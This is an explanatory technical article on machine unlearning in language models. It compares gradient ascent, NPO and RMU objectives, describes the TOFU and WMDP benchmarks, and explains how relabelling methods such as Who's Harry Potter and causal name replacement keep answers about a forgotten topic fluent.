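# Unlearning objectives that keep a language model's answers about the forgotten topic fluent

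## Why unlearning can make answers incoherent

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already learned from it. The original motivation was privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, and a model that can still recite someone's details is hard to reconcile with that right. With large language models, there are other reasons too. A publisher may want a novel removed, or a developer may want a chatbot to lose the knowledge of virology that would help someone build a weapon. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines the task as eliminating the influence of specific "unlearning targets", and the abilities that go with them, while preserving performance on everything else.

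Deleting the data and training a new model from scratch would do this by definition, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as the gold standard. For a large model, it is usually too expensive. Even with enough money, it might not be feasible, because the training corpora are so big that finding every passage about a given subject is hard, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. So researchers take the finished model and train it a little more, with an objective meant to undo part of the earlier learning. If the objective is crude, the model responds to questions about the forgotten topic by repeating one word until it reaches its output limit.

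### The general loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The usual measure of error is the prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$:

$$\ell(y \mid x;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta)$$

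In unlearning, the forget set $D_f$ holds the texts or question-answer pairs whose content the model should lose, and the retain set $D_r$ holds material on which the model should behave as before. In theory the retain set is all the remaining training data, but in practice it is a small sample of it. The standard of success is the retain model, which developers train without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as making the original model behave as if the forget set had played no part in its training.

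Nearly all the methods minimise a sum of two terms. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) writes it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. The forget term $\ell_f$ drives the unwanted answers out, the retain term holds the rest in place, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same structure with a minus sign in front of the forget loss. Methods differ mostly in what they put in for $\ell_f$, and that choice largely decides what the model writes once the old answer is gone.

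### Two test beds

Most experiments on the question use one of two benchmarks. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU* (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, starting from attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning. A retain model therefore takes little compute to train, since it only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the chosen authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" of the field.

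TOFU scores an unlearned model on forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of several false answers with that of a paraphrase of the true one. A statistical test checks whether the unlearned model's truth ratios follow the same distribution as the retain model's, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines accuracy-like measures on the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world.

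The other benchmark covers dangerous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts roughly 1,270 questions on biosecurity, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are used only for testing, and the training texts for forgetting come from other sources, such as biology papers and pages from the code-sharing site GitHub. A good result is accuracy near 25%, the level of guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Nobody has a retain model for this benchmark, because that would require retraining a large model without the hazardous texts.

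### Gradient ascent

The most obvious forget term is the old loss with its sign flipped. Training lowered the prediction loss on the forget set, so raising it again ought to reverse the lesson. Gradient ascent therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Unlearning can make answers incoherent because the prediction loss has no upper bound, as Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of one in ten. Cutting that to one in a hundred adds about 2.3 to the loss. Cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million adds the same amount, although no user would notice because the answer had already vanished from the output. The objective rewards both cuts equally, and it continues to reward further cuts however small the probability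 becomes.

Zhang and colleagues show what this does to the parameters, using a simple classifier with one row of weights $\theta_l$ for each label $l$. For an example $x$ whose correct label is $l$, the gradient of the ascent loss is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \big(1-\mathrm{softmax}(\theta x)_l\big)\,x$$

where the softmax term is the probability the model still gives the correct label. Once that probability is near zero, the gradient is simply $x$, and it stays $x$ at every later step. Ordinary training has a brake, in that examples the model already gets right produce small updates. Gradient ascent has none. For logistic regression, under some conditions on the data, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters move away from their starting point at a rate proportional to the number of steps. In a language model the same parameters also carry grammar and everything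 else the model knows, so a long enough march in any direction ruins all of it.

Even a bounded loss would not specify what the model should say instead, because its formula includes only the forgotten answer. Probabilities over the next token must sum to one, so lowering the true token's probability raises that of other tokens, and the loss is the same whichever tokens those are. A sensible wrong answer, an apology and a string of adverbs are equally good solutions as long as the true answer is improbable. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, arguing that methods supplying only negative feedback on the forget set give the model no guidance on how to respond to those prompts afterwards.

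*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on the 10% TOFU task, and asked it for the professions of an invented author's parents. Before unlearning, the model replied that Takashi Nakamura's father was a mechanic and his mother a florist, and added a remark about the perspectives this gave him. Afterwards, it repeated the word "always" until the output ended. The three automatic scores for this answer (the probability of the true answer, its word overlap with the reply, and an inverted truth ratio) were all 0.00, the best possible result on scales where lower means stronger forgetting. The researchers had the model pick the likeliest token at every step because this setting exposes failures. Random sampling might have produced more varied nonsense, but a better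 answer seems very unlikely.

Answers can become incoherent gradually, so that unlearning appears to have succeeded partway through training. Ji and colleagues followed one run in which the forget document concerned Isaac Newton and the retain term penalised changes in the model's predictions on other documents. After the first pass through the data (an epoch), the model still gave Newton's birthplace and birth date correctly. After the fifth, it replied politely that it could not know the birth details of historical figures, which is close to the desired answer. But by then it also claimed not to know when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was born, though he was not a target of the unlearning. After the tenth, its reply about Newton was "Sorry" followed by "Christmas" repeated many times, a word left over from the original answer, which placed his birth on Christmas Day. Its reply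 about Aristotle, whom the retain documents did cover, gave the correct year and then repeated "Christmas" in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues found that stopping at the fifth epoch is unreliable, because the right moment to stop varies from case to case with no clear pattern. On the 1% TOFU task, forgetting under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then dropped sharply.

The retain term doesn't reliably prevent this collapse either. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish on all four of their evaluation sets after only two epochs, even from methods that trained on retain data. One such model, asked about an invented author's plans, began a passable sentence about a successful series and ended it with "running running running". Yuan and colleagues show a model that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then drifts into "work work work". The retain term does help, though.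 When Zhang and colleagues increased its weight from 0 to 2, in combination with the gentler forget loss described next, both forgetting and utility improved, which surprised them. They guess that retain examples preserve the templates of ordinary answers while the forget loss removes the particular facts. If they are right, any coherence that remains in answers about the forgotten topic comes from training on text about other topics.

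### NPO and RMU

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the gentler loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one and rejected the other. NPO treats the forget-set answer as the rejected one and drops the preferred one altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(y\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

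Here $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ denotes the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,p(y\mid x;\theta)^{\beta}}{p(y\mid x;\theta)^{\beta}+p(y\mid x;\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models agree and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as under gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.02, so training nearly leaves it alone. Gradient ascent lacks this slowdown. In the same logistic-regression setting, the parameters drift with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slowdown disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

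Answers improve with NPO. When Yuan and colleagues asked an NPO-trained model to name an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, it answered fluently but gave the wrong name, Fatima Al-Sabah instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. But NPO still doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. Liu and colleagues quote a reply from an NPO-trained model that sensibly says the author's name is not mentioned, then adds the stray word "sierpina". Mekala and colleagues found that nonsensical replies remained common under NPO.

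Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP. RMU changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Its forget term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, and its retain term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

Yuan and colleagues call gradient ascent and NPO *untargeted* because they specify what the model should not say and leave its replies on the forget set open. *Targeted* methods specify the replacement, for instance by training on the same questions with "I don't know" as the answer. RMU is also untargeted with respect to text, since it specifies what the activations should become but not what the model should write. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) criticise RMU for this in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from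 Language Models*. They treat *seamlessness* as a separate requirement, meaning that the model should write coherently even when the prompt concerns the erased topic.

### Measuring coherence on the forgotten topic

Zhang and colleagues allow that nonsense on a forgotten topic may be tolerable if the only aim is to stop a model producing undesirable content. It fails the stricter aim of matching the retain model, which was not trained on the topic but still writes coherent sentences about it. Mekala and colleagues add a privacy concern, that gibberish may reveal to an outsider that someone removed information about the topic.

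The standard scores mostly don't measure whether answers are coherent. TOFU's forget quality is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to sentences that GPT-4 wrote in advance, not from what the model itself writes about the forgotten authors, and TOFU's model utility leaves those authors out. For WMDP, evaluators compare the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer. A model can therefore get an ideal result even if it would answer the same question in free text with "always always always".

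Researchers have therefore added measures of fluency, and *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common software framework for these benchmarks, now lists fluency among its utility metrics. The oldest approach uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) used a separate reference model to measure the perplexity of the unlearned model's output, and reported "NM" (not meaningful) when a single repeated character made up more than 80% of the text.

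Reverse perplexity (R-PPL), used by Gandikota and colleagues, measures how improbable the unlearned model's responses to forget-set prompts are under a different model. Lower values are usually read as more fluent. Mekala and colleagues warn that this measure can rate repetitive text as good prose. After fifty repetitions of "always", a model will assign high probability to another. Their own measure, forget utility, is the share of answers to forget-set questions that a judge model, GPT-4o mini, rates as sensible and consistent with the question. A gibberish classifier is a small model that estimates the probability that a text is not gibberish. It needs less compute than a judge model, but it will pass a well-formed sentence that contradicts the question. Refusal rate is the share of questions that the model declines to answer or answers by saying it does not know. A high rate on questions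 outside the forget set is a sign of over-refusal.

### Four proposals for what the model should write

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't specify what the model should write in place of the forgotten text, and there are four proposals for what it should do instead. The model could write plausible generic text, as a model that had never seen the forget set might. It could admit ignorance, after being trained to answer every forget-set question with "I don't know" or one of many variants. It could write what a novice in the subject would write, guided by how the original model distinguishes novices from experts. Or it could spread its probability almost evenly over the possible next tokens whenever the forgotten topic comes up, while a separate term in the objective protects its predictions on other text.

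## Relabelling with generic text in Who's Harry Potter

The view that an unlearned model should write as if it had never read the forgotten text goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?* by Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023). They tried to remove the seven Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B-chat. In a blog post about the work, they mention reports that Llama 2's training data included Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. The original model seemed to know the series. When given the generic opening "When Harry went back to school that fall," it continued with a detailed story set in J. K. Rowling's world.

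Eldan and Russinovich define the generic prediction for each token in the books as what a model would have predicted there if the books had not been in its training data. With these predictions, unlearning becomes ordinary training with different target tokens, and the model learns what to write in place of the old text. Nobody has a model trained without the books, so most of the method consists of estimating its predictions from one that was trained on them.

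### Two arguments against a negated loss

Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent. They acknowledge that it had worked in some privacy settings, but found it unpromising for the novels and use two examples to explain why.

Suppose the forget set has a scene in which Harry Potter walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is". The next token is "Harry", which the model can predict without knowing the novels because the name appears a few words earlier. A negated loss still penalises this correct prediction, so the model would unlearn the meaning of "my name is" rather than the books. Most tokens in a novel are likewise predictable from knowledge of English, and gradient ascent penalises them just as it penalises tokens that depend on the plot.

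The paper's other example is the phrase "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model gives almost all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione". If the text continues with "Ron", each step of gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Ron" a little. The steps are small at first because the factor $1-p$ in the gradient is only 0.01 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowest on the facts the model knows best. When "Ron" is no longer the most likely token, "Hermione" takes its place, which reveals just as much about the books. Training on other passages would lower the probability of "Hermione" in turn, but nothing in the loss favours a name from outside the series.

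By this argument, the model needs a plausible alternative to "Ron" that is unrelated to the novels. Eldan and Russinovich find one in two ways.

### The reinforced model

Training a model further on a book is much easier than untraining it, so Eldan and Russinovich started by fine-tuning Llama 2 for three more epochs on the Harry Potter novels. The result, which they call the reinforced model, mentions Harry Potter even when the prompt gives no reason to. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead".

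Comparing the reinforced model with the original (the baseline) shows which tokens come from the books. A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If more reading of Harry Potter raises a token's logit, the token probably owes some of its score to Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich therefore lower it:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

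Each $v$ is a list with one logit per token. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The constant $\alpha$, which *Who's Harry Potter* sets to 5, determines how much an increase lowers a token's generic score. The token with the highest generic score becomes the new label.

In this example with invented numbers, the text reads "Harry went back to class, where he saw" and has only three possible continuations.

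| Next token | Baseline logit | Reinforced logit | Increase | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 − 5 × 1 = 3 |
| Hermione | 7.5 | 8.4 | 0.9 | 7.5 − 5 × 0.9 = 3 |
| Tom | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

"Tom" becomes the label. Further training on the books raised the scores of both character names, so the formula lowers both at once, whereas gradient ascent would have lowered only the score of the name that appears in the text.

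The ReLU keeps a token's score from rising just because the reinforced model lowered its logit. Suppose the token "the" had a baseline logit of 4 and the reinforced model lowered it to 3. Without the ReLU, its score would be 4 + 5 × 1 = 9, higher than the score for "Tom". Eldan and Russinovich report that the version with the ReLU seems to give better results.

"Who's Harry Potter" identifies two weaknesses in its formula. First, further training on the books can change the ranking of names from the books instead of raising all their scores. Suppose the reinforced model follows the plot better and predicts Hermione in this scene, giving "Ron" 7.8 and "Hermione" 9. "Ron" then keeps its original score of 8, "Hermione" falls to 0, and the label is still "Ron". Second, when the prompt already names a major character, the original model gives the continuation such a high probability that further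 training barely changes it, which leaves almost nothing to subtract.

### Replacing the names

The other source of generic predictions is a translation of the books that replaces names such as Harry Potter with ordinary ones. Llama 2 continues the words "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" or "wizardry", while a model never trained on text about Harry Potter might continue with "art" or "the sciences". Running the same Llama 2 on the text with an ordinary name in place of Harry's gives a fair idea of what that other model would write.

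Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from across the Harry Potter series and asked it to list the names and expressions peculiar to the text, each with a replacement that would fit the passage but wasn't unique to the books. "Harry" became "Jon", "Ron" became "Tom", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They combined the lists into a dictionary that maps about 1,500 original expressions, which they call anchor terms, to their replacements.

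Eldan and Russinovich take the predictions from the translated text and train the model to make them after the original text. After "Harry Potter studies", for example, the model learns to continue as it would have continued for Jon. They aim to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. Giving the word "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon" would be simpler, but the model would still have the link under new names, and anyone could undo the change by swapping names in the prompt and translating the answer back.

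The two ideas come together in the algorithm that builds the training data. The formula above suggests running both models on the same text, but the algorithm runs the baseline on the translated text and the reinforced model on the original. If $y$ is a block of the books and $\tilde{y}$ its translation, the generic score is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}}(\tilde{y}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}(y) - v_{\text{baseline}}(\tilde{y})\big)$$

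This largely fixes both weaknesses. In the invented example, the baseline is now given the text about Jon, and might give "Ron" a logit of 2, "Hermione" 1.5 and "Tom" 5. The reinforced model is still given the text about Harry, and its logits are 9, 8.4 and 5. "Ron" and "Hermione" both drop to −33, and "Tom" stays at 5. It no longer matters which friend's name the reinforced model scores higher, or whether the original model already gave those names a high probability, because the baseline logits now come from a text where neither name belongs.

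### Keeping the names consistent

Translation can also produce labels that are inconsistent with the original text. For example, where Harry says "Hi, my name is Harry", the translated text has a boy called Jon introduce himself, so the prediction for the last word is "Jon". Using that prediction as the label for the original text trains the model to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way did write such inconsistent passages.

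Who's Harry Potter makes two changes. It leaves an anchor term's later appearances in a block of text out of the loss, so the model gets no training on the second "Harry". It also lowers the scores of the replacements for terms that have already appeared, which makes "Jon" an unlikely label anywhere in a passage that has named Harry. These changes remove some of the training signal. A block is 512 tokens long, and a main character may appear in it many times, but only the first mention gets a generic label.

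The code also has to track positions, because "Mystic Academy" has a different number of tokens from "Hogwarts" and Llama 2 splits "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

### Training on the labels

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. If $y_{<t}$ is the original text before position $t$ and $g_t$ is the label there, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log p(g_t \mid y_{<t};\theta)$$

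apart from the positions left out for consistency. Unlike the loss of gradient ascent, this one has a floor.

In one labelled passage, Hermione clutches at Ron. The label for "Ron" is "her", which would make sense if she were clutching at something of her own. Later, "Jack" replaces "Harry", probably instead of "Jon" because the score for "Jon" had already been lowered. The label for "Ravenclaw" is "the", and where the characters direct their wands into every corner, "gaze" replaces the wands.

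The method has no retain term. It probably doesn't need one because much of a novel is ordinary English, and the label at an ordinary word is usually something the model would have predicted anyway. Training on the forget set therefore teaches the model the changed names while also training it to write normally, in the same contexts where gradient ascent produces gibberish.

The training text was the novels (2.1 million tokens) plus another million tokens of synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. According to Microsoft's model card for the released model, fine-tuning took 120 steps and half an hour on four A100 chips. Meta's original training of the model took more than 184,000 GPU-hours.

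### What the model wrote afterwards

The new answers are fluent. One answer to the question of who Harry Potter is describes him as a British actor, writer and director. Another, from the model card, describes him as a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes who is passionate about sharing his experience of glucose monitors. In other outputs, Harry's two best friends are a talking cat and a dragon, and Ron and Hermione go to the park to play basketball instead of going to the Gryffindor common room as they did in the original model's version.

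All of these answers are made up, yet stated with complete confidence. In their blog post, Eldan and Russinovich attribute this to Llama 2, which tends to make something up when asked about a name it doesn't know. That is plausible, and it fits the aim of imitating a Llama 2 that doesn't know the books. But the labels also contain hardly any examples of admitting ignorance that the model could learn from, since a label drawn from a novel always continues the story.

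To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts from random passages, each alluding to the books without asking about them directly. GPT-4 then scored the completions. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) later reused the scoring prompt. A completion with details unique to Harry Potter counted five times as much as one that only shared its themes, such as an unprompted mention of wizards, and lucky guesses didn't count. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 inaccurate as a judge and checked the final model's completions by hand. A second score is the average probability, over 30 prompts, that the next token is one peculiar to the books. The table lists both scores with the model's predictions for the words "Harry Potter studies".

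| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Next token "magic" | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.076 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Next token "at" | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.146 | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
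| Next token "the" | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.275 | 0.442 | 0.574 |
| Next token "law" | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.027 |

Most of the fall in familiarity comes in the first 20 steps, when the probability of "magic" has barely changed. Two other tokens, "Div" and "Def", vanished in those steps. They are presumably the beginnings of Divination and Defence Against the Dark Arts, school subjects in the novels. "Magic" is an ordinary word that the dictionary often leaves in the translated text (it turns house-elves into "magic servants"), so it makes sense that it took longer to disappear. The rising probability of "the" is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because the next word could still be a magical one.

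Another prompt tests whether suppressing one name promotes the next. It ends with Harry climbing the headmaster's tower to tell "Professor", and the original model divided its probability between the first tokens of Dumbledore (0.72) and McGonagall (0.28). After 20 steps both had dropped, and the leading token was "S", at 0.25, with "Qu" at 0.04. These are probably the beginnings of Snape and Quirrell, two more of Harry's teachers. The substitution didn't last. By step 40 "S" was down to 0.05 and the other three were gone, and by step 120 the probability was spread over many beginnings, none above 0.16. Relabelling could suppress all four names because the labels penalize every name from the books, whichever one the text uses.

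Eldan and Russinovich repeated the experiment on Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. They describe the results as very similar.

### The cost, and what each ingredient contributes

The next table compares the original model, the full method after 120 steps, and a version that uses only the translated text ($\alpha = 0$). For the translated-text version, Eldan and Russinovich searched for the settings that kept benchmark scores highest while matching the full method's familiarity score. The benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes-no tests of science, reading and common sense.

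| Benchmark | Original | Full method | Names alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

The full method costs between half a point and about two and a half points on each test. Some of that was avoidable. Every benchmark slipped a little between steps 80 and 120, while the completion score for familiarity stayed where it was. (The scores on Microsoft's model card are in fact those of step 80, although the card gives 120 steps of training.)

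The reinforced model without the name changes achieved little. No combination of settings cut the completion score by more than a factor of 0.3, and unlearning still failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". Changing the names therefore produces most of the forgetting, while the reinforced model reduces the damage to other abilities. The reduction is clearest on WinoGrande, where the score fell five points with the name changes alone and less than one with the full method.

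Multiple-choice tests can miss changes in free writing. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared the answers of the original model and the released unlearned model to the same prompts. One language model described how the two sets of answers differed, and another used the description to guess which model had written answers it hadn't seen before. No description helped on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fewer than one in 15 helped on average. About 10 in 50 helped on a set of unfinished sentences, many of them about named people and things. There the unlearned model more often left blanks, repeated the prompt or gave someone the wrong occupation. The effect is mild, since the best description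 scored only 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, but one would expect it from a method that trains a model not to follow one name with the facts that belong to it.

### Never having read the books

Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama 2's training data, so they could not compare their model with a retain model, which would be trained on the same data without the Harry Potter books. Their results show that their model stopped writing about Harry Potter, but not that it writes what a retain model would.

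The unlearned model probably differs a good deal from one trained without the novels. A model that had missed only the novels would still have met Harry Potter in encyclopedia articles, film reviews and fan sites. It could probably name his best friends and would be unlikely to call him a British director. The method instead approximates a model that has never heard of Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich treat the loss of encyclopedia-level knowledge as a side effect, which further training on the lost material could repair, whereas the model card lists it as part of what the model should forget. This goes further than necessary for a publisher who wants a novel removed, though a person who wants their private details gone might want exactly this.

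Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) have since made a real comparison on a small scale. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, they trained two models of a billion parameters each, one on web text plus the seven novels and the other on the web text alone. Their design confines information specific to each source to its own set of neurons, which they can switch off. With the Harry Potter neurons off, the first model did no better than the second at predicting the text of the novels or answering questions about them. They then gave the first model the opening words of the series, about Mr and Mrs Dursley of Privet Drive. With the neurons on, its continuation mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. With them off, it produced a grammatical and dull report of a city council approving an offer in Durham, Massachusetts, with no trace of fantasy.

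This is probably the closest anyone has come to seeing how a model that never read the books would write, and it is plainer than what Eldan and Russinovich's model writes. Given a prompt about a wizard hailing special transport in London, their unlearned model wrote "Magic Express" instead of the Knight Bus, and it called the bank run by goblins the "Academy of Magic". Some of the difference comes from the prompts, which mention wizards and goblins, and from the small size of Ghosal and colleagues' model, which would wander off almost any topic. But the dictionary must contribute too, because it swaps the names and keeps the genre, so the labels read like a story about another school of magic.

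### Limits

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. Asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model listed a "Hogwarts School for Magic" and credited it to an invented series called "Harry Hex". Asked for the insult that wizards use for people of non-magical parentage, it still answered "Mudblood". They considered these leaks the kind of thing one could learn from Wikipedia, and guessed that they survived because the training text didn't cover merchandise, theme parks and the rest of the Harry Potter world outside the books. They also warned that their tests used ordinary prompts and might miss knowledge that a determined attacker could extract, so they released the model and invited others to try. Within weeks, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reported getting correct answers about the books from it.

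The dictionary is another weak point because GPT-4 already knew the novels. It could recognise "Felix Felicis" as unique to them and suggest "Fortune Elixir" as a replacement. It would have no such knowledge of an obscure book or a private person's records. Eldan and Russinovich say that names could still be extracted without that knowledge in preliminary experiments, and suggest that counting unusual phrases could find the rest, but they left a proper study to others. Later work has improved how the dictionary is used. Notably, *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the name changes from a causal model that includes the original method as a special case.

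The most serious doubt raised in Who's Harry Potter is whether the method would work on non-fiction. The Harry Potter novels are full of invented words, and nearly every one marks a place where the model has something to forget. A textbook has few such words, and it teaches ideas and the relations between them. If someone replaced the name of one virus with another in a laboratory manual, the procedure would remain, and the model's predictions on the translated text would still follow it.

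## Plausible alternative answers from name changes and preference training

Two papers from 2024 also aim for plausible answers but change how the model learns them. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu and colleagues applied the name changes to Wikipedia articles about real people instead of novels, and worked out which probabilities the changes should approximate. Mekala and colleagues dropped the dictionary and had the model write its own false answers, then trained it to prefer these to the true ones, a method they call alternate preference optimization (AltPO).

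### The target's knowledge as a confounder

Wilhelm Wattenbach was a German historian born in 1819 in Rantzau, a town in Holstein. Liu and colleagues want a model to forget everything about Wattenbach but still know where Rantzau is, although his Wikipedia article covers both. They call this targeted unlearning. Gradient ascent on the article would damage the model's knowledge of both, because the loss applies in the same way to text about the person and text about the town.

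Given the words "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", the original model predicts "Rantzau". Liu and colleagues describe this with three variables: the input text $X$, the output $Y$, and the facts about Wattenbach, $E$. The facts are a confounder, meaning a common cause of the input and the output. The sentence contains "1819" only because that was his birth year, and the facts also determine the town. The input also affects the output directly, because the name of a town should follow "in the town of" whoever the sentence is about. The unlearned model should keep this direct effect and lose the association that comes from $E$.

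To separate the two, Liu and colleagues imagine that the facts could have been different, so that Wattenbach might have been born in New York in 1923. A standard result in causal inference, the backdoor formula, then gives the direct effect:

$$p(Y\mid do(X=x)) = \sum_{e} p(Y\mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The notation $do(X=x)$ means that someone sets the text by hand, so the text is not evidence about the facts. Each possible set of facts $e$ therefore keeps its ordinary weight $p(E=e)$, even if the text mentions 1819. The original model supplies only one term of this sum, the one for the true facts. Liu and colleagues get the other terms by treating any other person's life as one that Wattenbach might have had.

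### Three steps, repeated for 20 names

The first step replaces the name in the input, so "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" becomes "Paul Marston was born in 1819 in the town of".

The new sentence still contains Wattenbach's birth year, which could cause the model to produce facts about him. The second step therefore adds an instruction before the sentence, telling the model to complete a passage about Paul Marston. When Liu and colleagues left the instruction out, the final model invented more facts and was less resistant to attacks.

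The third step changes the name back in the output. Later in the article, where the text says "Wattenbach", the original model will predict "Marston". Liu and colleagues move that probability to "Wattenbach", and they find all such places with a program that detects which words refer to the same person. Without this step, the training would teach the model that a passage about Wattenbach can turn into one about Marston halfway through. Eldan and Russinovich had earlier handled the same problem by leaving later mentions out of the loss. Liu and colleagues show how severe the problem can be by using famous replacement names and skipping the third step. When they used Donald Trump as the replacement for the target Dany Robin, the trained model answered a question about Robin's birth name with "Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump".

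Liu and colleagues repeat the three steps with 20 names and average the results. They then train the model to match this average, the teacher, at every token of the article by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Who's Harry Potter kept only the highest-scoring token at each position as a label, but doing so here would discard the spread of probabilities that averaging produces.

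The formula calls for an average over the lives of everyone in the world, but in practice GPT-4 made up the 20 names, because obscure names gave better forgetting. The average is therefore over the model's guesses about unfamiliar people. This is arguably closer to the goal, since a model that had never read about Wattenbach would also have to guess about him.

The causal picture also fails for some sentences. In "Germany is the birth country of", the person's name comes last, but the person is the reason the sentence mentions Germany, so the output determines the input. Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting such text in the style of Wikipedia, where most sentences start with the person. The text need not be true, since a version trained on fictitious biographies forgot nearly as well as the version trained on the real articles. This would help anyone who wants to erase a person's data without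 handling it again.

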